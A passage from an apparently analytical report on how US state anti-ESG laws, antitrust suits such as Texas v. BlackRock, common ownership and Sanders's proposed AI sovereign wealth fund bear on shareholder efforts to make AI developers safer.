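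West Virginia's House Bill 2862, also from 2023, focuses on voting. It requires the state's investment boards, and anyone who votes on their behalf, to vote the boards' shares in beneficiaries' financial interest. Without such a rule, a fund could invest for purely financial reasons but leave its votes to a manager with other aims.

The table applies the Texas and Florida tests to four possible votes at an AI company. West Virginia's test should give much the same results as Florida's.

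| Vote and reason | Could Texas list the manager? | Could a Florida pension fund cast it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results, to reduce the risk of lawsuits | No | Yes |
| Delay a model, to spare the fund's other holdings a larger loss | No | Unclear |
| Delay a model, solely to protect the public | No | No |
| Stop powering data centres with gas, to protect the climate | Possibly | No, without a financial reason |

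It is unclear whether Florida's law allows the second vote, because its definition refers to the risk or returns of "an investment". If that means each holding separately, a fund could not ask an AI company to give up profit to benefit the banks and insurers the fund also owns. If it means the whole portfolio, universal-owner theory provides a valid financial reason.

### The laws in court

The American Sustainable Business Council, a business association, sued Texas in 2024 after the comptroller listed funds run by two of its members. In February 2026, in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, Judge Alan Albright of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled Senate Bill 13 unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it. He found that the law's phrase "any action" could include warning about fossil fuels or joining a climate group, which the First Amendment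 protects as free speech. He also found the law too vague for firms to know how to comply. Firms had claimed an ordinary business purpose, but the comptroller listed them without explaining why he rejected their claims. A manager who said an AI safety vote protected clients' other investments could get the same treatment under a similar law.

Texas appealed, and on 29 May the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce the law while the appeal is pending. The one-sentence order did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026) reports that two judges appointed by Democrats joined the order. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock* lists no decision on the appeal itself.

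Texas may drop its appeal after its newly elected officials take office, which would probably bring Albright's injunction back into force. Repealing the law would still take a vote of the legislature. Democrats won every statewide race in November, including the one for attorney general (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). It was their first sweep of the statewide offices in decades (Drusch, 2026, *Meet the 18 Democrats who swept into Texas’ statewide leadership*).

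Oklahoma's law closely resembled Texas's, but it failed for a different reason. Don Keenan, a retired state employee, argued that it violated the state constitution, which requires public pension money to serve the "exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and running the plan. In April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court agreed, holding in *Keenan v. Russ* that the law gave the public employees' pension fund a "dual purpose" because its trustees also had to help stop financial firms from boycotting energy companies. The court did not decide whether the law restricted free speech. Todd Russ, the state treasurer, responded that his office was discussing the "appropriate path forward" with the Solicitor General, according to OK Energy Today's *Supreme Court rules anti-ESG law is unconstitutional* (2026).

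The Oklahoma ruling would also restrict supporters of AI safety, because a law ordering the fund to vote for safer AI whatever the effect on pensions would give the fund a second purpose too. The court took a broader view than New York's judges of who may sue. It allowed Keenan's case even though the treasurer argued that Keenan's pension would stay the same whatever happened to the investments.

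Missouri's rules applied to private financial advice. An adviser who took account of a "social objective or other nonfinancial objective" had to get the client's signature on a statement written by the state. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, sued and won in August 2024. The judge found that the rules were overridden by federal law, were vague and violated free speech. According to SIFMA's *Court Strikes Down Missouri Rules That Violate Federal Law* (2024), the rules treated anything other than maximum return as non-financial, which could have included diversification or a client's tolerance for risk. Missouri ended the case by dropping its appeal and paid $500,000 towards SIFMA's legal fees.

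None of these three cases settled whether a shareholder vote is speech or commercial conduct. A state has more freedom to penalise conduct than speech, so the answer could determine whether a state may refuse to hire a manager over the manager's votes on AI.

### What the laws cost

The best-known estimate comes from *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2022), by the economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov. Texas Senate Bill 13 and a similar state law on the gun industry took effect in September 2021. Five of the largest municipal bond underwriters, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, then left the state's market. Garrett and Ivanov compared local governments that had relied heavily on those banks with others that had not, before and after the banks left.

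Borrowing costs rose more for the governments that had relied on the departing banks. Fewer banks bid for bonds sold at auction, and their bids varied more, which is consistent with weaker competition. Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas governments would pay an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest over the life of the bonds on the $32 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. That is 0.9% to 1.7% of the amount borrowed.

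The comparison is sensible, but it cannot separate the effect of the energy law from that of the gun law. Governments that used the biggest banks may also have sold larger or more complicated bonds, which could have done worse when interest rates rose in 2022. Eight months is also a short period, and other banks may since have replaced those that left. The plaintiffs' president, David Levine, says Senate Bill 13 cost Texans "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to ESG Post's *Texas judge rules fossil fuel boycott ban unconstitutional*. Garrett and Ivanov's estimate is also in the hundreds of millions, but it covers both laws.

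The estimate also concerns the rules on public contracts, not those on pensions. Oklahoma's public employees' fund estimated that selling would incur $9.7 million in commissions, taxes and fees, less than 0.1% of its assets. Russ disputed the figure and argued that the fund could recover the cost through new managers' lower fees and better returns, in one case over six years.

How much these laws cost pension funds depends largely on how they are drafted. Indiana's pension agency warned in 2023 that the first version of a bill against ESG investing could cost it $6.7 billion over ten years, largely because it might lose access to many outside managers. After legislators amended the bill, the estimate fell to about $5.5 million. A rule like Florida's on how a fund votes should cost little directly, since the fund can keep its investments and managers. It could still be expensive if it stopped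 funds from pressing for precautions that would have prevented a large loss.

### Why asset managers vote less often for ESG proposals

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, reports how often it supports environmental and social proposals in each voting year, which ends in June. Westcott gives figures for ISS.

| Year | BlackRock's support | ISS's support |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 47% | 68% |
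| 2022 | 22% | 55% |
| 2023 | 7% | 41% |
| 2024 | 4% | 43% |
| 2025 | Under 2% | 10% |

State laws probably explain only part of this decline. BlackRock's support more than halved between 2021 and 2022, before most of the laws existed. ISS's largest drop came after 2024, when the federal government had turned against ESG investing and SEC staff had made it riskier for large investors to press management. BlackRock says proposals became more prescriptive or asked for things companies had already done. The growing number of proposals from conservative groups, which most large investors reject, also lowers these percentages. Without those proposals, ISS's support in 2025 was 13%. BlackRock's drop to 7% coincided with the main wave of state laws in 2023, but that is weak evidence that the laws caused it. A better test would compare managers that depend heavily on money from states that have such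 laws to managers that don't.

There is clearer evidence that political pressure made BlackRock leave climate groups. It quit one in January 2025, citing confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas took BlackRock off the list that June, after the company had left two climate initiatives, and that the comptroller called this a "meaningful victory". The loss of Texas business alone would hardly have forced BlackRock to leave, since the $8.5 billion that the state's school fund withdrew in 2024 was less than 0.1% of what the company managed. Texas had also sued BlackRock by January 2025, so the effect of the list is hard to isolate.

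The clearest case of a state law changing votes comes from Texas. To comply with the state's law on proxy advice, As You Sow changed the voting policy it offers investors. The policy now supports management on every item at companies incorporated or based in Texas, including SpaceX, so an investor who followed it would vote against any AI safety proposal that SpaceX's board opposed.

### Whether a ban on voting is neutral

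Supporters of these laws, like other critics of stewardship, argue that officials should leave such causes to legislatures and not pursue them with workers' savings. Their case is particularly strong where membership is compulsory, because a teacher, for example, has to contribute to the state pension plan to keep the job and cannot move the money elsewhere if trustees use it to campaign.

Judge James Ho made a related argument in a solo concurrence to *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), in which the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its law. He wrote that the law "is about spending, not speech", and argued that a state may decline to do business with firms that discriminate, much as the federal government attaches conditions to its grants. Oklahoma Chief Justice Dustin Rowe argued in dissent that the constitution lets the elected legislature decide how pension money is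 invested, according to NonDoc's *Energy Discrimination Elimination Act*.

Opponents reply that forbidding a vote is also a political choice. Barring a state's pension funds from supporting safety proposals makes those proposals more likely to fail, which suits company managers who don't want the scrutiny. The Texas and Oklahoma laws go further, because they use pension money to protect a favoured industry. Russ described Oklahoma's law as a way to ensure that fund managers invest solely for financial reasons, yet it required trustees to dismiss managers for a reason other than performance.

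This objection is much stronger against boycott lists than against Florida's rule, which bars trustees from voting for AI safety out of concern for humanity and from voting against it out of loyalty to the technology industry. The rule would be reasonable if officials applied it evenly and accepted a well-supported estimate of losses across the portfolio as a financial reason. If they accepted only financial arguments they already agreed with, the rule would in effect become a boycott list.

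### Whether AI safety would meet the same backlash

Conservative groups already use shareholder proposals to press AI companies. By Westcott's count, they filed 152 proposals on all subjects in the first half of 2026. They did best on concerns they share with the left, such as AI data ethics and the exploitation of children online. ISS backed the National Legal and Policy Center's proposals on AI data at Alphabet and Meta, but opposed the three proposals that left-leaning sponsors filed at Alphabet on government misuse, board oversight and misinformation. A Republican treasurer could therefore support some AI proposals without seeming to endorse ESG investing.

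AI regulation also divides both parties. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Ron DeSantis, who signed Florida's law against ESG investing, later called for state rules on AI, while President Trump has tried to curb such rules. In 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that his own party's legislators had passed.

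State attorneys general from both parties have made requests that resemble shareholder proposals. In December 2025 about forty of them wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots that encourage delusions or harm children, and asked for safety tests before release, outside audits and a way to report incidents. West Virginia's Republican attorney general was among the organisers. The attorneys general wrote as law enforcers, though, and state treasurers and pension boards have said much less about AI safety. A West Virginia fund that voted for an outside audit could cite the letter as evidence that unsafe chatbots expose companies to lawsuits, which is a financial reason for the vote.

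The backlash against climate investing was strongest in states that depend on oil, gas or coal. If AI follows that pattern, opposition will come first from states that have attracted data centres and AI companies, whichever party governs them. Those states would have little reason to object to a request for test results, but a campaign to delay new models could threaten local investment and lead to calls for a boycott list. In Republican states, requests to prevent foreign governments from stealing model weights, or to protect children, would probably meet the least opposition.

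Investors that campaign jointly also risk being accused of collusion. Ten Republican attorneys general have warned plastics and packaging groups, along with 80 of their member companies, that agreeing on common recycling targets may be illegal collusion, Westcott reports. Similar claims had already helped break up climate alliances among banks, insurers and asset managers. Public funds that jointly asked every AI developer to adopt the same safety tests could face the same accusation, even though a common standard would stop careful developers from losing customers to careless ones.

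## Common owners of rival AI companies and the suit against BlackRock

An investor who owns shares in both Microsoft and Amazon gains little when one takes a customer from the other, and bears part of the harm when both rush out AI models to stay ahead. Economists call such investors common owners. They might prefer a slower and safer AI race than a founder who owns only one of the companies would. Common-ownership theory is about this rivalry among AI companies, while universal-owner theory is about the harm they do to the rest of the economy. Weaker rivalry is a concern in antitrust law because common owners also profit when competitors stop undercutting each other's prices. Thirteen US states have sued three asset managers on that theory.

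### How shared shareholders could change a company's aims

Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out the standard model in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). They assume that a manager tries to please shareholders in proportion to their control, and that shareholders care about all the shares they own. The manager of company A then maximises

*A's profit + λ × B's profit*

The weight λ (lambda) depends on how far A's shareholders also own its rival, B:

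*λ = Σ(votes in A × stake in B) ÷ Σ(votes in A × stake in A)*

Each sum includes all of A's shareholders. Suppose an index fund manager owns 20% of each company, a founder owns 20% of A and none of B, and small investors own the rest of A. Each small investor adds almost nothing to either sum. With one vote per share, λ is (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.5.

Suppose A can launch a model three months early by cutting its tests short. This would earn A $4 billion and cost B $10 billion, partly because both companies would have to lower their prices. A manager who cared only about A would launch early. With λ at 0.5, the manager weighs A's $4 billion gain against half of B's loss, or $5 billion, and waits. A finishes its tests, but customers don't get the lower prices.

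The formula can give results that are hard to believe. If the founder sold all their shares to small investors, λ would rise to one, and A's manager would treat B's profit as equal to A's own, even if the index manager held only 5% of each company. If the founder instead had enough extra votes to decide everything alone, λ would be zero.

### Adding shared ownership to the race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e*, which they call enmity, measures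 how much the team minds losing.

If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level Δ lower than the leader's level, *s*. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is how bad losing is compared with a disaster. The follower therefore cuts safety if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot go above that level without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If the lead is 0.3 and losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

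Combining this with O'Brien and Salop's model is an inference, not an established result. Suppose the losing company earns nothing, but its manager gives the winner's profit a weight of λ. A rival's safe victory is then worth λ to the manager instead of zero, so enmity falls from 1 to 1 − λ.

| Weight on the rival's profit (λ) | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
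| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The percentages illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate any real risk. But the algebra shows that the follower's owners matter most, because the leader cuts safety only to stop the follower from overtaking. If index funds owned all of the leading company but a founder with no other investments controlled the follower, the leader would have to cut safety just as much.

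Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This matters for investors who want more disclosure, because a detailed account of what a company's next model can do might speed up the race. A report on how the company oversees its tests reveals little that a rival could use.

Common ownership could also speed up research. The economists Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed that common owners may want companies to spend more on research when rivals can easily copy the results, since the owners profit from the copies too. AI developers learn a lot from each other's work, so their common owners might support more spending on new models.

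### The evidence from airlines

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu published the best-known test of the theory in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They studied fares on American airline routes from 2001 to 2014 and found that fares rose when the airlines on a route came to have more owners in common. They estimated the effect at 3% to 7% of the ticket price. To rule out other causes, they also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes for reasons unrelated to airlines.

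In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the evidence. Azar and colleagues had used a measure that combines investors' stakes with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. Dennis and colleagues found that the measure's link with fares came from the passenger shares, not the stakes. This is a serious problem because passenger shares and fares can move together for many reasons other than common ownership, such as an airline cutting its flights.

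It was also unclear how an index fund could influence the price of a flight. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz proposed an answer in 2023. They found that where common ownership is higher, executives' wealth depends less on their own company's performance. Executives with less to gain from beating a rival may compete less hard, even if investors never mention prices. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies taking common ownership into account.

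The claim that common owners have weakened competition is therefore unproven, and the case for it is weaker still in AI. Founders and senior staff at AI developers often hold much of their wealth in their own company's stock, which gives them strong reasons to try to beat rivals.

### Who owns more than one AI developer

Index managers' holdings overlap the most across rival AI companies. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street own about 9%, 8% and 4% of Microsoft and about 8%, 7% and 3.5% of Amazon, where Jeff Bezos owns about 8%. In O'Brien and Salop's formula, λ is the weight a company gives a rival's profits relative to its own. If small shareholders have no influence, λ is about 0.9 for Microsoft and 0.75 for Amazon. It is near zero for Alphabet and Meta if their founders make all the decisions. But Microsoft and Amazon depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic for leading models, and index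 managers control neither developer.

Some state funds and technology companies have also invested in several of the start-ups.

| Investor | AI start-ups it has funded | Other interest in AI growth |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Data centres |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI | Data centres |
| GIC and Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | Data centres and listed technology shares |
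| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cloud computing and its own models |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cloud computing and its own models |
| Google | Anthropic, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Cloud computing and its own models |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Chips |

The right-hand column is a problem for the theory, because a common owner that also supplies the AI companies may well want them to move faster. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them, so a slower race would probably cost it more in sales than it gained on its stakes in them. The Gulf funds have a similar reason to want full data centres.

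Google's stake in Anthropic is a simpler case because its effect on Google's incentives does not depend on what Google's shareholders want. If a new Google model reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Google would lose $1.34 billion on its 13.4% holding. That gives Google a λ of about 0.13, even though its founders can outvote its other shareholders. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so it lacks this reason to compete less aggressively.

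The start-ups seem more worried about their secrets leaking than about pressure to slow down. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. MGX, which took part in that round, invested in xAI two months later.

### Whether the race has slowed

There is little sign that these common owners have reduced rivalry. Developers still release new models every few months, even though the investors they share put in far more money in 2025 and 2026 than before. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards, it pointed to competitors that would carry on. A company run for common owners would have had less reason to worry about those competitors. Anthropic's chief executive later announced a training delay, and nothing suggests that shareholders had asked for it.

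This does not rule out a small effect, because nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved under separate owners. Comparing companies with more and less common ownership would not help much either, because there are so few developers. Microsoft and Amazon have the highest λ among the big listed companies and have been slower than Google to produce leading models of their own. That fits the theory, but they may also have been slower because they could buy access to a partner's models.

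### The states' case against the asset managers

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over coal, and two more states joined in January 2025. The three managers owned shares in all nine of the country's listed coal producers. Their combined stake was between 25% and 34% in seven of them, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. The states allege that the managers used these shares to make the companies mine less coal, and that this raised electricity bills and the managers' profits.

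The states rely mainly on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares in a way that may substantially lessen competition. It exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment", as long as they do not use the shares to lessen competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whether or not anyone owns shares. Some of the states also accuse BlackRock of misleading customers by pursuing climate goals with money from funds it had marketed as not having such goals.

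The allegation of an agreement is based on the managers' membership in climate groups. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative in 2021, two of them on the same day. BlackRock and State Street also belonged to Climate Action 100+. These two then voted against coal company directors over poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard held talks with at least four of the coal companies.

The states say that between 2019 and 2022 the price of coal from the southern Powder River Basin, in Wyoming, rose by 21%, but the listed companies there cut output by 18% while privately held producers raised theirs by 6%. This comparison is the states' best evidence, since both groups faced the same prices. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the cost of their mines, and the result depends heavily on the years chosen. If the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had cut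 demand, output rose.

Coal's longer production history also supports the asset managers' case. American production peaked in 2008 and has mostly fallen since (S&P Global, 2025), but it rose for much of the period covered by the suit. Berman Tabacco, a law firm, reports that BlackRock called the states' theory "absurd" because it would mean coal producers conspired with their own investors to mine less.

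### What the federal agencies told the court

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce federal antitrust law, supported the states in May 2025. Their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025) argues that a passive investor loses the exemption by using shares in competing companies to reduce competition. The agencies added that good intentions are no defence, and that a restraint on competition can be illegal even if output rises, because output might have risen more without it.

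The FTC and DOJ also said that a passive manager can discuss board size, executive pay and public reporting with a company. An investor that gives up passive status can push a single company to change its strategy, even if the company then produces less. The danger arises when the investor also owns the company's rivals and discourages them from competing. According to *FTC and DOJ Provide Critical Clarity on Passive Investment Rules* (Dulani and Warr, 2025), this was the first time the agencies explicitly confirmed that talks about governance are compatible with passive status.

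### The ruling and Vanguard's settlement

On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed three of the 21 claims, all under state consumer protection laws, and let the rest proceed. At that stage he had to assume the states' factual allegations were true. He found it plausible that the managers had enough shares to influence the coal companies, noting that the Supreme Court had once found a 23% stake sufficient. He also found it plausible that they had agreed to act together, since they had joined the same groups at about the same time and shared a "moral imperative" to fight climate change.

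Judge Kernodle's treatment of disclosure matters most for AI. BlackRock had explained some of its votes by saying that a company reported too little about climate risk, which resembles the reporting requests that the agencies consider harmless. Kernodle nevertheless counted those votes as a use of shares to reduce competition, because the managers had also signed pledges that implied less coal. A vote for an AI safety report could look similar if the funds behind it had publicly promised to slow AI down.

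Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) argues that the ruling does not prove that considering climate risk is anticompetitive. The judge had not yet examined the economic evidence, and investors can still press companies to reduce many climate risks without losing the exemption.

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $29.5 million and follow "Passivity Commitments" for five years, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. It will not ask companies to take specific steps to cut carbon emissions, and it must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large investor network. Some terms also apply to AI. Vanguard's American funds must vote and engage solely for investors' financial benefit, and may not pressure a company by threatening to sell its shares. NYU Stern's *Vanguard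 Settles on ESG* (2026) adds that Vanguard agreed not to oppose directors over environmental and social conduct, but can still engage on governance.

When a public pension fund invests through Vanguard's American funds, its manager can therefore ask how a board oversees AI, but can make almost no threats over the harm a model does to the public. The settlement also requires Vanguard to make reasonable efforts to offer investors a choice in how it votes their shares, which the pension fund could use.

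BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the suit. In March they asked the judge to remove claims based on higher electricity bills, arguing that electricity customers are too far removed from the sale of coal. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for such indirect buyers, as MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026) reports. The states also rejected the managers' argument that a Supreme Court decision on antitrust damages blocks the suit, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

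NYU Stern considers the managers' case strong because cheaper renewable energy explains the fall in coal better than membership of a climate group does. That seems right for the long decline, but it does not explain why private producers' output grew.

### Asking AI companies to slow down together

Suppose Norway's fund, CalPERS and New York City's pension funds write to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking each to delay its next model by six months and telling it that the others have received the same letter. The federal agencies' statement relies on a similar case, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two cinema companies had sent identical letters to eight film distributors, asking them all to restrict later showings of certain films. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation was enough for a conspiracy, even without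 an explicit agreement. If all four AI developers delayed after receiving the funds' letter, a court could find that they and the funds had conspired.

A safety motive would probably not protect the funds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. The funds could argue that testing makes AI models better products, which courts do consider, but a fixed delay for every company would still look like an agreement to restrict supply.

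Public funds would have a stronger argument than the coal defendants that they have little influence over the companies they own. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of a typical listed company, so several public funds together would hold far less than the coal defendants. They also could not outvote the founders at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic. Their limited influence would help them against a Clayton Act claim, although the law sets no minimum stake. It would help less against a Sherman Act claim, which depends on the agreement and its effect on competition, not on share ownership.

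Public owners may also have some immunity. Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to states acting as sovereigns, but courts have not settled how far this protects a state acting as an investor. A 1984 law shields local governments from antitrust damages, though not from court orders. Foreign states can usually be sued in American courts over commercial activity, which probably includes investing. A fund without immunity would risk its members' savings, since private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

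The table ranks joint requests by how risky they seem under the agencies' statement and the court's ruling. No court has ruled on any such request involving AI.

| Joint request | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress to require safety tests | Very low | The law protects joint lobbying of government |
| Publish how the board reviews safety tests | Low | It concerns governance and public reporting |
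| Publish the company's own rule for halting training | Low to moderate | Each company chooses its own rule, but rivals may copy it |
| Adopt one outside testing standard | Moderate | It can improve quality, but may also delay products or exclude rivals |
| Disclose future release dates and computing plans | High | Rivals could use the information to coordinate |
| Delay all new models by six months | Very high | It directly restricts supply |

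Funds can lower the risk further by making their own decisions. Norway's fund does not coordinate its votes with other investors, so its support for a safety proposal is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Several funds may reach the same view independently, and parallel votes are not illegal by themselves. But a group that makes its members promise to vote against any director whose company refuses to slow down would closely resemble the alleged coal agreement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) lists joint initiatives, parallel public commitments, meetings with management and similar votes as the conduct the judge relied on.

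Trustees who want to show in writing that a delay benefits the whole portfolio should explain that the gain comes from fewer accidents at banks, insurers and other companies. If their memo also counted higher AI prices as a benefit, it would support the case against them.

Funds that want a common testing standard could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Funds that want a coordinated slowdown would do better to ask the government to act. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can allow companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and these give the companies a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also require every developer to wait, so that companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

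## Governments as shareholders and the bill for a public half-share in AI companies

Public funds that jointly asked AI developers to slow down would risk an antitrust suit, and the founders of several developers could refuse anyway. A shareholder that owned half of each company would be much harder to refuse. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the US government that half-share. President Trump has discussed smaller, voluntary stakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own proposals.

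### What the bill would do

The bill would impose a tax, payable in stock, on companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics or large AI models. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. The government would receive half of every class of stock, including any with extra votes, regardless of what the company's charter allowed. Whenever the company later issued more shares, it would owe the government an equal number.

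Existing shareholders would pay for the public half-share, because each would own half as much of the company as before. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office values the public stake at $7 trillion. If Norway's fund owned 1.5% of the affected companies, it would lose about $105 billion. American pension funds would also lose money, but their members would share in the payments to citizens.

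Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. The bill also bars any entity with another business from "holding" an AI company. This presumably refers to parent companies such as Alphabet, but the bill does not define "holding", so it is unclear whether pension funds could keep their shares.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the government's shares. The president would choose members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, own no AI stock and have spent at least two years away from any affected company.

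The sponsor's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one seat as requiring "AI safety expertise". The bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI, so someone whose only experience was in deploying AI would qualify. Another member would represent public safety or national security.

### How the commission would handle a dangerous model

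Suppose a listed developer's tests show that its new model can break into payment systems, and the chief executive wants to release it in two weeks. The bill does not require the company to notify the commission, show it the test results or wait for its approval. The commission could act only through shareholder votes and the directors it had elected.

The government might have elected every director, because the bill requires the commission to elect as many representatives as its shares allow. In an ordinary board election, a shareholder who casts more than half of the votes can win every seat. If holders of a fifth of the other shares did not vote, the government's 50% stake would carry 56% of the votes cast. Sanders, however, wrote in the New York Times that the government would have equal representation on each board, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000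 a month* (2026) also describes seats in proportion to the stake.

With a majority of directors, the commission's representatives could order more tests, postpone the release or dismiss the chief executive. If the board were evenly split, a tied motion would fail. That would stop the release if the company's rules required board approval, but not if they let the chief executive release the model alone. A commission that cared about safety should therefore start by making board approval compulsory.

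The government's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals. A six-month delay might prevent an attack but also eliminate jobs and use up the company's cash, so the directors could justify either choice. Other shareholders could not sue over the decision, because the bill protects the directors from liability even when they act against the company's financial interests.

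The commission would have more trouble if a rival was about to release a similar model. The government would own half of the rival too and could in principle stop the two from racing, but the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct, or has that effect. If it delayed both models for six months, the companies' other shareholders could argue that it had broken this rule. Applying a published testing standard to each company separately would be safer, though even that might bring their release dates into line. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but his bill gives the commission much clearer power over one company than over a race between several.

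At Anthropic, the founders and a trust each hold a single share with special powers, and the bill would apparently create a second share of each kind for the government. The commission and the trust could then block each other's candidates for the board, which might leave seats empty during a dispute over a release.

The public might never learn how the government's directors voted. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter and a report on boardroom decisions every year. But the annual report would cover only commissioners who sit on company boards, and another clause bars commissioners from doing so, so the report would cover nobody unless Congress corrected the mistake.

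### The bill's prospects

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, though the general idea has supporters in both parties. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

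The Congressional Research Service thinks companies or their shareholders might challenge the law in court. They would probably argue that the government was taking their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. They could also argue that the law imposes a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The government would reply that it was taxing a business activity and collecting the tax in stock. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking of property, but few taxes require a company to give up half its ownership.

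The commission's independence might not survive a court challenge either. Under the bill, the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies since 2020, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of several independent boards while the members' lawsuits continued.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

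In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. The Financial Times reported that the company also suggested giving the government 5% of its stock, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage, and other developers might have to give up 5% too. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out in its essay *AI* that Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to receive the shares and set rules for selling them.

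Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a different kind of fund in October. It would hold 5% of the company's shares, and the board could add 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. The money might go to charities or directly to groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic would own the fund, so it would not be a public fund in the usual sense. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee it.

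| Proposal | Stake | Owner | Who would vote the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class | US Treasury | The seven-member commission |
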